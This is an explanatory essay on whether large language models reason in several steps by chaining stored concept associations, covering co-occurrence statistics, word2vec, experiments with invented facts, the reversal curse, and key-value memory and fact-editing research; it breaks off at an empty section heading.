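# Do Stored Concept Associations Explain Multi-Step Reasoning in Language Models?

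## The hypothesis and its four claims

A large language model is a neural network that estimates which word is likely to come next in any stretch of text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting it slightly whenever its estimate is wrong. The model can do other tasks, such as translation, by predicting the next word. *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Stanford HAI, 2022) gives the example of a user who writes "The Swahili translation of 'artificial intelligence' is" and lets the model finish the sentence.

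Some questions require several facts, each applied to the result of the last, and larger models have generally answered more of them than smaller models have. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation, which has prominent defenders, is that large models have room to store abstract associations between concepts, while small models mostly store which words occur together. Multi-step reasoning would then consist of following stored associations from one to the next. This explanation combines several claims, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for the others.

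### From text to next word

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study by the AI company Anthropic of its own Claude models, describes how the model processes them. At each token's position, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. At the start, this vector holds little more than the token's identity. Each layer of the model in turn reads the vector and adds something to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed table of numbers to get a score for every word in the vocabulary.

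A layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at the end of "the animal that spins webs" can include information that earlier layers computed at "spins". The feed-forward part transforms the vector at each position separately. The model's parameters, or weights, determine what both parts do. These are numbers, billions of them in a large model, that are learned in training and stay fixed while the model answers.

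This design imposes two limits. Any information a model uses that isn't in the prompt must come from its parameters, so the number of parameters limits how much it can store. And a layer can build only on what earlier layers have computed, so the number of layers, the model's depth, limits how many dependent steps the model can perform before it outputs a word. Developers who build a larger model usually increase both, and they tend to increase training computation too. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) notes that most families of models had scaled computation roughly in proportion to parameters. Comparing small models with large ones therefore cannot by itself show which of these increases caused a difference in performance.

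The running example is a prompt from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the Claude study for general readers: "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The answer requires two facts, that spiders spin webs and that spiders have eight legs. Each use of a fact is called a hop, so this is a two-hop question. "Spider" is the bridge entity, the middle item that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

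A model that answers "8" directly has reasoned implicitly, within its layers. It could instead write a chain of thought, stating that the animal is a spider and that spiders have eight legs before giving the number. These written steps change the task because "spider" becomes part of the input, so the model can start its next prediction from the first layer with the bridge already supplied. Without written steps, the model has to identify the spider and use that information in a single pass through its layers.

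### Four claims that can fail separately

The storage claim is that models store concept associations as well as co-occurrences. Co-occurrence is how often words appear near each other in text, regardless of how the things they name are related. "Spider" often appears near "web" and "fly", but co-occurrence counts don't record that spiders make webs and eat flies. A concept association is a stored link between what the words stand for, and a model can use it in contexts and wordings unlike those it learned it from.

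If a model's knowledge regularly failed when the wording changed, that would count against the storage claim. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, tested this with a reverse dictionary task, in which the model reads a description and supplies the word. For example, "Earth's natural satellite" and "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" share no words, but both should lead to "moon". LLaMA3-70B, an open model from Meta, supplied the right word for about 80% of descriptions after one worked example and for 89% after 24. This is good but not decisive support for the claim, because the descriptions were of familiar objects and the text that models train on contains many definitions.

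The scale claim is that larger models store more associations and more abstract ones, but one part could be true without the other. A larger model could use its extra parameters to store more facts, such as the birth years of minor officials, with each fact still tied as closely to its wording as in a smaller model. A fair test would use only facts that a small model and a large model both know, and ask for them in unfamiliar wordings or in another language. If the small model did as well as the large one, then the increase in size would have added associations without making them more abstract.

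On the chaining claim, a model answers a multi-step question by feeding the result of one association into the next. Right answers alone do not establish this. "Webs", "legs" and "eight" turn up together in many texts about spiders, and a model could get from question to answer by that shortcut without ever arriving at the spider. So the evidence has to come from the model's internal activity. If correct answers regularly came out with no trace of the bridge entity inside, or if researchers overwrote the bridge and the answer stayed the same, the claim would be in trouble. (When Anthropic's researchers overwrote "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.)

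The hops also need separate tests, because a chain can break at either one. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) first tests whether a prompt that describes the bridge entity makes the model recall that entity more strongly. It then tests whether stronger recall brings the final answer closer to the one the model gives when the question names the entity directly. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier studies in which a model correctly retrieved the bridge entity but its higher layers often did not use it.

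The emergence claim, the most ambitious of the four, is that larger models can do things smaller ones cannot because this store of associations has grown. It requires the storage, scale and chaining claims to be true, but they are not enough to establish it, since a large model could hold abstract associations and chain them and still owe its new abilities to its extra layers. It would count against the emergence claim if a new ability appeared in a model whose store had not grown, or if the store grew a great deal and the ability to combine facts hardly changed.

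There is some evidence for the latter. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) compared 41 models on questions they had to answer without writing out any steps. Larger models got slightly more of them right in every family. The best performers were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so the result may not hold for current models.

### Defenders and opponents

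Geoffrey Hinton defended the hypothesis in a podcast interview, Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*. Old-fashioned autocomplete, he said, stored triples of words and predicted the third from how often it had followed the other two. He argued that modern models instead find structure that different things have in common, because encoding things through their common structure is more efficient. His example was the question of why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. By his account, GPT-4 answers that the scales of energy and time are very different, but that a hotter heap generates heat faster, just as a bomb that has produced more neutrons produces further neutrons faster. Hinton believes that the model has understood both as chain reactions and uses that understanding to compress the information into its weights. If so, he added, it will have done the same for hundreds of analogies that people have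 not yet seen. He also expects models to reason more and more as they get bigger.

One answer is weak evidence for this. The comparison may have appeared in GPT-4's training text, and even if it did not, a good answer does not show how the weights store the two facts.

The argument from compression also has a gap. Small models have the most need to compress, while a model with parameters to spare could store compost heaps and atom bombs separately. Compression alone therefore does not predict that abstraction grows with size. Hinton's argument needs a further premise, perhaps that the training data grow along with the model, or that a shared structure takes up a good deal of room before it saves any. Hinton also does not rely on size alone. When the interviewer asked whether reasoning would come from feeding a model's thoughts back into it or from scaling the model up, he answered that models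 get better at reasoning as they grow. But he went on to argue that they must also start using the results of their reasoning to correct their intuitions, as the Go-playing program AlphaGo did.

Xu and colleagues defend a more careful version of the hypothesis. They measured how similar each model's internal representations of various concepts are to one another, then compared these patterns of similarity across models. Models whose patterns resembled that of LLaMA3-70B also scored higher on a range of language-understanding and reasoning tasks, with a correlation of 0.83. They infer that models with sufficient scale and good training data can converge on a shared conceptual structure. The finding fits the hypothesis, but it cannot show that the structure produces the reasoning, because the same correlation would appear if some models were simply better overall. Their measure of a model's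 complexity also combines its size with its training data, so it cannot isolate the effect of a larger store of associations.

Not everyone accepts that language models contain concepts. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), Hinton remarked that some scientists still call the whole thing "just a statistical trick". *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known case against attributing understanding to language models. It argues that languages pair form with meaning, but the training data contain only form, so a model that learns from them has no access to meaning. The paper calls such a model a stochastic parrot because it stitches together sequences of linguistic forms from its training data according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning".

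They give two reasons why the output still looks like understanding. Readers habitually assume there are beliefs and intentions behind any fluent text, even when there are none. Models had also done well on tests of language understanding partly by using accidental cues in the test data, as researchers showed by altering the data to remove those cues.

Part of this dispute is over the definition of meaning. In slides for a talk, Bender (2024) defines meaning as a relationship between linguistic form and something external to language. She grants that words with similar distributions in text often have similar meanings, but denies that tracking those distributions amounts to understanding. By her definition, a link inside a model between "spider" and "eight legs" is not meaning, even if it survives rewording, because nothing connects it to actual spiders. The storage claim does not require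 such a connection. Xu and colleagues report that others believe meaning arises from the relationships among concepts, which text might supply.

Experiments on model internals will not settle that disagreement, and a defender of the storage claim can leave it open. But the parrot description is also an account of mechanism, which experiments can test. If a model only stitched together sequences from its training data, there would be little reason to expect a reusable representation of "spider" between the question about webs and the answer.

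### Rival explanations

Wei and colleagues are sometimes cited as a source for the hypothesis, but they offered it as one possibility among several. They were studying emergent abilities, which larger models have and smaller ones lack, and found few compelling explanations for them. One possible explanation was that more parameters and more training plausibly allow better memorisation, which could help on tasks that need knowledge of the world. For instance, a model may need enough parameters to hold a compressed version of the whole knowledge base in order to answer factual questions without looking anything up. This idea is related to the hypothesis but more modest, because it involves no growth in abstraction and concerns knowledge more than reasoning.

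They suggested that a reasoning task with *l* sequential steps might need a number of layers at least proportional to *l*. A model with too few layers would then fail the task even if it had stored every relevant fact.

Wei and colleagues also considered the choice of metric, since a strict scoring rule can make gradual progress look sudden. If a problem takes five steps, errors at each step are independent, and only the final answer earns credit, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time will solve about 8% of the problems, and one that gets each step right 90% of the time will solve 59%. On six tasks, they examined a finer measure based on the probability a model assigns to the correct answer. This measure was already improving in small models whose ordinary scores were close to chance. They considered the choice of metric an incomplete explanation at best, because jumps also occurred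 on many classification tasks, where the lack of partial credit could not explain them.

There are two other rival explanations. One is that a model may fail to combine facts because its training text stated them separately and gave it little practice in combining them. In that case, different training text would help, but a larger store of associations would not. The other is that large models may do better mainly because they write out intermediate steps, so they don't have to complete the whole chain of reasoning in a single pass through the layers.

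Wei and colleagues point out that an ability may emerge in a smaller model if the training data are of higher quality, which makes it hard to explain the ability by the number of parameters alone. But their evidence on written steps suggests that size matters, because in the models they surveyed, a chain of thought beat a direct answer only once the model was large enough.

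## How a concept association differs from word co-occurrence

The storage claim requires a clear distinction between co-occurrence and concept association. Co-occurrence is easier to define because it is a count of how often words appear together.

### Counting the company words keep

Raw counts are misleading, since "the" appears near almost every noun. Researchers therefore compare how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance. The standard measure is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

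PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The numerator is the probability of finding x and y within a few words of each other, and the denominator is what that probability would be if the two words occurred independently. A PMI of zero means the words appear near each other exactly as often as chance predicts.

Suppose a small collection of text contains a million pairs of neighbouring words. "Spider" is the first word in 1,000 of these pairs, while "web" is the second word in 2,000 and "the" in 60,000. If words were paired at random, we would expect "web" to follow "spider" twice and "the" to follow it 60 times. If the actual counts are 40 and 60, the PMI of "spider" and "web" is log(40/2), or about 3.0 with natural logarithms, and the PMI of "spider" and "the" is log(60/60), which is zero. Only "web" follows "spider" more often than chance would predict, even though "the" follows it more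 often overall.

PMI(x, y) equals PMI(y, x), so the score of 3.0 doesn't show that spiders make webs rather than the reverse. PMI also ignores negation. Repeating "whales are not fish" throughout a book would raise the PMI of "whale" and "fish" as much as repeating "whales are fish".

Two words can also be related without ever appearing together. British writers say "lorry" and American writers say "truck", so the two words may never appear in the same sentence. Their PMI would then be the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity, and practitioners often replace it with zero. But both words appear near "driver" and "cargo". This similarity in the words they appear with is called second-order association. Suppose "lorry" has PMI values of 3.0, 2.5 and 0 with "driver", "cargo" and "venom", and "truck" has 2.8, 3.2 and 0. As vectors, these lists have a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means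 the same direction and 0 means nothing in common. "Spider", with values of 0, 0 and 3.5, has a similarity of 0 to both.

Word2vec, a popular program for representing words as vectors, turns out to exploit this kind of table without ever building one. Its best-known training method takes real pairs of neighbouring words and mixes in k random pairs for each real one. Every word has one vector for its role as the central word, w, and another for its role as a neighbour, c. Training raises the dot product w·c for real pairs and lowers it for random ones. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what this procedure aims at. They isolated the part of the training objective that depends on a single pair:

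#(w, c) log σ(w·c) + k · (#(w) #(c) / |D|) · log σ(−w·c)

Here # stands for a count, |D| is the total number of pairs, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The first term pulls the dot product up each time the pair occurs in the text. The second pushes it down in proportion to how often random sampling would produce the pair. Setting the derivative to zero gives the point where the two forces balance:

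w·c = PMI(w, c) − log k

So word2vec is implicitly splitting a huge table of PMI values, shifted by a constant, into two thinner tables of vectors. (Church and Hanks had introduced PMI to language processing in 1990, long before word2vec.)

The result assumes vectors long enough for each dot product to be set independently of the others. In practice they are far too short. Levy and Goldberg's tests on Wikipedia used vectors of 100 to 1,000 numbers for a vocabulary of 189,533 terms. Such vectors cannot reproduce every cell of the table, so training fits the frequent pairs roughly and leaves larger errors on rare ones. Words with similar rows tend to get similar vectors, although Levy and Goldberg said they knew of no formal proof that the method guarantees this.

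### Abstract structure from counts

Short vectors can recover structure that is missing from the counts for the words concerned. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, took a table of co-occurrence statistics for 25,000 words from the English Wikipedia and deleted every entry that paired one month with another. They then computed vectors of 1,000 numbers from what remained. The months still formed a circle in calendar order. (They left out May, which is also a common verb.)

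The months' order came from their co-occurrence with other words. "Ski" appears more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse, so the time of year affects co-occurrence throughout the vocabulary. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to put the months back in order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help. Karkada and colleagues explain that deleting the month pairs did so little damage because it changes only 12 × 12 entries in the table, while the table's main patterns grow stronger with the number of seasonal words.

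This is second-order association at work, and what it recovers is fairly abstract. No pair of words states that the year is a cycle.

A similar result holds for categories. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, started from WordNet, a database that records, for example, that an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. Words close together in this hierarchy co-occur more often on average. For example, "tree" appears more often with "plant" than with "organism". From this regularity alone, they proved that the strongest patterns in the co-occurrence table should separate the broadest categories first. After a first pattern that varies only with a word's level in the hierarchy, the patterns separate animals from plants, then birds from fish and flowers from trees, then finer categories. The proof covers only idealised trees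 in which every category splits in two, and it ignores random variation between word pairs, but the predicted order also appeared in word2vec vectors and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google.

Both results complicate the idea that abstraction requires more capacity. If the vectors in the month experiment had been as long as the vocabulary, their dot products would have reproduced the table, including its gaps where the months should be. Compressing the table into shorter vectors filled those gaps. In Nava and Wyart's theory, longer vectors add finer distinctions to existing broad ones. A table of word vectors is much simpler than a language model, so the claim about scale could still be true of language models, but co-occurrence statistics alone give no reason to expect abstract categories to appear last.

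Transformers, the networks behind current language models, appear to start from the same statistics. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) derived formulas for a transformer's weights early in training in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*. The formulas combine three statistics of the training text: which word directly follows which, which words come after similar words, and which words appear anywhere earlier in the passage. In a collection of simple stories, the first links "red" with "truck", the second "happy" with "sad", and the third "fish" with "pond". When they trained a three-layer model on those stories, its weights matched the formulas closely, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 after 30 passes through the text and above 0.7 after 100.

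Second-order association can treat opposites as similar. "Happy" and "sad" fill the same slots in sentences, so any method that compares slots will rate them as alike without identifying them as opposites.

Im and colleagues also examined Pythia-1.4B, an open model with saved copies from throughout its training. The model's internal associations agreed strongly with their formulas at first, then drifted away, starting in the earlier layers. The researchers interpret this drift as the model acquiring richer knowledge that goes beyond association. They may be right, but the measurement only shows that the three statistics describe the model less well as training continues, not what replaces them.

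A model trained on text receives only sequences of words, so it must learn any concept association from the same data as word co-occurrence. The two differ in what the model stores and what it can do with it. A model that has merely learned to make "Paris" more likely whenever "France" and "capital" are nearby will correctly answer "What is the capital of France?", but it will also tend to say "Paris" after "The capital of France is not". A model that has stored the fact as a concept association should handle the negation, name the country when given the city, and use the city to answer a further question.

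### One set of facts, two kinds of text

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) tested these differences in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*. They invented 20 countries, gave each a capital city, and made each city famous for an animal. For example, the capital of Andoria is Copperton, which is famous for its lion. Because the facts were invented, a model could learn them only from the text the researchers supplied, which they wrote in two versions.

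The Narrative version states each fact in ten different wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton" and a sentence describing Copperton as Andoria's seat of government. The Referencing version only implies the fact. One of its three templates assigns a colour to each of four cities, with green for Copperton, then states that the capital of Andoria is coloured green. The other two templates are multiple-choice questions whose answer is a letter. The colours, letters and decoy cities are random.

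Zhang and colleagues describe the Referencing text as free of co-occurrence between country and capital. This is true within a single passage, because Andoria appears with the decoys as much as with Copperton. But if each passage draws new decoys, as their description suggests, Copperton appears in every passage about Andoria's capital, while any given decoy appears in only some. The text as a whole therefore still contains some co-occurrence between country and capital, though it is weaker.

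A more important difference may be the word that the model has to predict. The model can use "Andoria" and "capital" as cues to finish the Narrative sentence with "Copperton". Finishing the Referencing passage with "green" requires it to work out which city is the capital and then look up that city's colour, so this text gives the model practice in using the fact.

The researchers continued the training of three existing models on one version or the other, a procedure known as finetuning. The models were LLaMA 3 8B and LLaMA 3 70B, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma 7B. They then measured two ratios. In the formulas, h is the country, r is the relation "capital city", t is the right city and t′ is a random other city:

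comparison ratio = p(t | r, h) / p(t′ | r, h)

negation ratio = p(t | r, h) / p(t | not r, h)

The comparison ratio is high if the model favours Copperton over other cities as the capital of Andoria. The negation ratio is high if the model favours Copperton after "is" but not after "is not". A model that had learned only co-occurrence would have a high comparison ratio and a negation ratio close to 1, because "not" hardly changes which words are nearby.

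Narrative training produced that pattern. The logarithm of the comparison ratio was between 13.6 and 22.1 in the three models, a very strong preference for the right city. The logarithm of the negation ratio was 0.003 or less, where zero means that "not" made no difference. After Referencing training, the logarithm of the comparison ratio was lower, between 2.1 and 6.5, but that of the negation ratio rose to between 1.6 and 3.4, which shows that these models had learned that the city was the capital.

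The same split appeared when the researchers asked questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after five worked examples.

| Model and training text | Simple question | Two-hop question | Reverse question | Indirect reasoning | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B, Narrative | 100 | 38.8 | 52.5 | 65.0 | 58.2 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, Referencing | 100 | 92.5 | 97.5 | 84.0 | 98.8 |
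| LLaMA 3 70B, Narrative | 100 | 35.0 | 36.2 | 61.0 | 42.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B, Referencing | 97.5 | 91.2 | 95.0 | 94.0 | 100 |
| Gemma 7B, Narrative | 100 | 36.2 | 49.9 | 55.0 | 53.1 |
| Gemma 7B, Referencing | 95.0 | 81.2 | 92.5 | 68.0 | 98.8 |

A simple question is "Which animal is Copperton famous for?", and every Narrative model answered all of these correctly. From these questions alone, a tester would have concluded that the models had learned the facts. The reverse question gives the animal and asks for the city. An indirect question might be "Which runs faster, the famous animal of Copperton or that of Northbridge?" Narrative models scored 55% to 65% on indirect questions, which is not far above guessing because there are two possible answers. The two-hop question is "Which animal is the capital of Andoria famous for?"

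The multiple-choice scores are weak evidence because two of the three Referencing templates are multiple-choice questions, and Zhang and colleagues warn that training on them makes a near-perfect score meaningless. The two-hop scores are better evidence because neither version of the text contains two-hop questions. LLaMA 3 8B's two-hop score rose from 38.8% to 92.5% with no additional parameters or facts.

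Narrative training also taught the model some usable facts, though. The model scored 38.8% on the two-hop questions, whereas guessing among 20 animals would give about 5%.

### Size and location

The hypothesis predicts that the larger model would rely less on co-occurrence, but LLaMA 3 70B showed no sign of this on the invented facts. After Narrative training it scored lower than the 8B model on every task except the simple questions, where both scored 100%, and its negation ratio was just as close to 1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tendency to learn co-occurrence seems independent of model size.

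There are two reasons to be careful with that conclusion. First, the researchers updated all the weights of the smaller models but trained only a limited set of added weights for the 70B model, so size was not the only difference. Second, in another test, on real facts that had recently entered Wikipedia, the original narrative wording lowered the larger model's accuracy less. After finetuning on that wording, the 8B model answered 61.3% of the multi-hop questions correctly, compared with 74.6% after finetuning on Referencing text. For the 70B model, the figures were 77.9% and 85.7%. But the 70B model had already answered 49.7% of the questions correctly before any finetuning, compared with 27.4% for the 8B model, so it may have had less to learn. On this evidence, a preference for co-occurrence persists at 70 billion parameters, but it is unclear whether it weakens.

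The two kinds of knowledge were also stored in different layers. Zhang and colleagues located them by restoring the finetuned weights to their earlier values, layer by layer, and checking which questions the model could no longer answer correctly. After Narrative training, answers to simple questions depended mainly on changes in the middle layers, while performance on the reasoning tasks depended on changes in the lowest third. After Referencing training, both depended on the lowest third.

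They used this to get more out of the Narrative text. After training a model on it, they reset the upper two-thirds of the layers and trained again on the same text. The reset erased the co-occurrence shortcut, so the model had errors to correct again and the lower layers kept learning. Two-hop accuracy rose from 38.8% to 51.2% in the 8B model and from 35.0% to 46.2% in the 70B model. This supports their explanation that a model learns co-occurrence more quickly and then has no remaining error to make it learn the fact properly. Training only the lowest third from the start barely helped (40.5% for the 8B model), apparently because the co-occurrence statistics were then stored in those layers instead, so the lower layers can hold either kind of knowledge.

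These results come from finetuning on two styles of text, and the clearest of them rest on only 40 invented facts. Pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns most of what it knows, presents a common fact in far more than ten wordings. Some of those texts mention the fact only in passing, as the Referencing passages do. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this variety may be why models acquire usable facts in pretraining at all. If so, a model could store a common fact as a concept association and an obscure one as little more than word co-occurrence.

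### Frequent words and one-way facts

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, proposed that heavy reliance on co-occurrence in the pretraining text is one of the main causes of factual mistakes. They found that large language models are vulnerable to co-occurrence bias, which means preferring a word that often appears with the subject over the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues give the example that a model may name Toronto as the capital of Canada because "Toronto" appears with "Canada" so often. They add that the bias does most harm to the recall of rare facts.

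Frequency effects don't always indicate shallow storage. A model will do worse on rare facts however it stores them, because it has had fewer chances to learn them, and the same is true of people. The Toronto error is stronger evidence of shallow storage, because the training data presumably states many times that Ottawa is the capital, yet the model answered with a city that is often mentioned alongside "Canada".

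Models can also fail to retrieve a fact when the surrounding words change. In *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) found that they could easily change which fact an open-source model retrieved by altering the context, even without changing the meaning of the facts. They suggest that some words in the context act as clues to a memory, as one would expect if the model stored co-occurrences. A concept association should be less sensitive to such changes, although people also recall things more easily with the right cue. These findings are about models from 2023 and 2024 and do not establish how strong either effect is in current ones.

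The reversal curse is a different kind of failure, in which a model that has learned "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" often cannot answer when asked who Mary Stone's husband is. Berglund and colleagues named the problem in 2023, and *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) still described it as a basic failure of current models. It applies to facts that a model has to recall from its weights. Models have no difficulty reversing the sentence about Tom Smith if it is in the prompt.

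PMI is a symmetric measure of co-occurrence, so it does not explain the reversal curse. A model that had stored only the PMI of "Tom Smith" and "Mary Stone" could get from either name to the other. The curse fits better with a one-way statistic, such as how often one word follows another, which next-word prediction rewards learning. Either way, the stored link falls short of a concept association, since anyone who knows that two people are married can get from either person to the other.

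Wang and Sun asked whether the transformer design itself was the cause. They trained small transformers on invented facts built from six relations, each with its inverse, as "husband" is the inverse of "wife". For one group of entities, the training data included every fact in both directions. For another group, they included only one direction and tested the models on the other. The important change was that each entity had a single vector of its own instead of a name made up of tokens, so the models worked with concepts from the start.

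Under these conditions, the models learned to reverse facts. Wang and Sun scored them by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first in the model's ranking and 0.5 if it always comes second. Scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.975, and models with one layer did about as well as models with 18. The scores are slightly inflated, because each is the model's best on the test questions at any point in training. But they are still very strong evidence that a transformer can learn a reversible association.

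The difficulty arises when entities have names. Wang and Sun suggest two causes. One is that a model forms different representations of Mary Stone in its lower layers, when she is the subject of the input, and in its upper layers, when she is the answer it is about to output. Nothing in the design ensures that the two representations stay linked, so what the model learns about one may not carry over to the other.

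The other cause is interference between similar names. If "Mary Stone" and "Mary Stein" activate many of the same units in the network, an update meant for one also shifts the representation of the other, in proportion to the overlap. The model then mixes up facts about the two people as it learns them.

To address the curse, the researchers built a model that predicts the representation of the next concept rather than the next word. This considerably reduced the curse, and adding memory layers that keep concepts apart reduced it further. However, the researchers had to specify where in the network the concept representations were, and in the earlier experiment they had supplied the concepts ready-made. A language model trained on ordinary text gets neither kind of help, and has to form its concept of Mary Stone from a name whose parts also appear in thousands of other names.

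## How associations are stored in a model's weights

A model stores everything it has learned about spiders as numbers in its weights. The usual account is that these weights work as a lookup, where some respond to the input and others supply whatever is associated with it. This explains a lot, including why a wider model mixes up its memories less. It explains less well how some models link items that were never paired in their training data. To account for these links, some researchers propose that the relative positions of concepts hold part of the knowledge.

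### Keys and values

The feed-forward part of a layer consists of two large matrices with a simple function between them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, interpreted the two matrices as a memory. Leaving out constant terms, the layer computes

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the vector at one position in the text. Each row of K is a key. The layer takes the dot product of x with every key, and f turns negative results into zero. This leaves one coefficient per key, which measures how well the input matches it. Each row of V is a value, and the output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its key's coefficient. If x matched only the seventh key, the layer would add a multiple of the seventh value to the residual stream and nothing else. Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, so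 if this interpretation is right, most of the model is memory.

To find out what the keys respond to, the researchers examined a model with 16 layers of 4,096 keys each. They sampled ten keys per layer, collected the 25 sentence openings from the training text that activated each key most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly repeated wordings. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes". In higher layers, more of the patterns were topics. One key in the last layer responded to passages that were all about television shows but shared no obvious wording. A key like that could serve as the input side of a concept association.

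The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of possible next words and compared its top word with the word that actually followed the key's best-matching text. These words almost never matched in the first ten layers. In the upper layers they matched up to 3.5% of the time, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but that still leaves most values without a readable meaning. A typical input also activated hundreds of keys in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any value. The layer's prediction therefore usually combines many entries, and a fact is unlikely to have its own entry.

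### Two facts in one matrix

A simpler model treats a whole matrix as the memory. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) traces this idea to work by Anderson and Kohonen in 1972, and notes that any linear transformation can serve as an associative memory. To store a set of pairs, multiply each value by its key, which gives a table of numbers, and add up the tables:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

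If every key has length 1, multiplying W by one of the keys gives

W k₁ = v₁ + v₂ (k₂ · k₁) + …

The first term is the right value. The rest is interference, and it grows with the overlap between keys.

Suppose the output is a pair of scores, the first for "eight" and the second for "six". The value for eight legs is then (1, 0), and the value for six legs is (0, 1). If "spider" has the key (1, 0) and "ant" has the key (0, 1), the keys do not overlap and each returns its own value. But spiders and ants have a lot in common, so a model may well give them similar keys. Suppose the key for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8) instead, which overlaps with "spider" by 0.6. The matrix now has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and "spider" returns (1, 0.6), so "eight" still scores higher than "six", but by 0.4 instead of 1.

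Adding bees, with six legs and the key (0.6, −0.8), changes the second row to (1.2, 0). "Spider" then returns (1, 1.2), so the memory now gives spiders six legs.

Training can store associations more accurately than simple addition because it keeps adjusting the weights when the output is wrong. For spiders and ants alone, a matrix with the rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) returns both values exactly. But no matrix of this size gives the right answer for all three animals. The keys for "ant" and "bee" add up to 1.2 times the key for "spider", so their scores must add up to 1.2 times the spider's scores. If "six" scores highest for both insects, it must also score highest for the spider. A third dimension would solve the problem because the three keys could then point in independent directions.

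This arithmetic also works when the stored pairs are not facts. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a matrix of the same form that stores co-occurrence, with keys that stand for single words and values that record how likely every other word is to come next. A model could use such a matrix to store "spider" with "web" because the words appear together, or to store the fact that spiders make webs, so finding a lookup inside a model does not establish the storage claim.

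### Editing a fact

If a matrix in the model works as a lookup, researchers should be able to find the one that holds a given fact and change it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried this on GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They first ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which made the right answer less likely. They then repeated the noisy run but restored one internal vector to its value from the first run. If that made "Seattle" likely again, the vector must have carried information the model needed. Replacing internal activity this way is called activation patching, and this version is called causal tracing.

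Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. The researchers then separated the contributions at that token and found that the feed-forward layers accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6. They proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve stored information about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt.

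To test the proposal, Meng and colleagues developed an editing method called ROME. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME computes a key k* from the model's activity at the end of the name and searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes one matrix:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

This adds one more key-value pair to the sum. Λ is proportional to v* − Wk*, the difference between the value the researchers want and the one the matrix currently returns. C describes the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it limits interference with other memories. In a test on 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% before editing. Ordinary finetuning of one layer did almost as well, at 99.6%. On a harder set of made-up facts, Meng and colleagues report that ROME's edits still worked when the prompts were reworded and did not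 affect other subjects, while each of the other methods they tried achieved only one of these results.

Editing a layer can change a fact even when causal tracing locates that fact elsewhere. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) examined 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Causal tracing placed many of these facts well outside the layers that ROME normally edits, yet ROME achieved 99% of the maximum possible improvement at its usual layer and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Most edits worked, which left little variation for tracing to explain and may account for part of this small increase. Even so, a successful edit shows only that a layer can hold a new association strong enough to override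 the old one, which may be stored elsewhere.

An edit may also fail to change what the model knows. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) points out that standard tests of editing contained no negative examples. It added negation and fact-checking questions and found that even the best methods often owed their reported success to shortcuts. Zhang, Li and Wu found a similar problem with their Narrative training, which made a model say "Copperton" whether or not the sentence contained "not". Passing a rewording test is therefore weaker evidence of a concept association than it appears.

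### More features than dimensions

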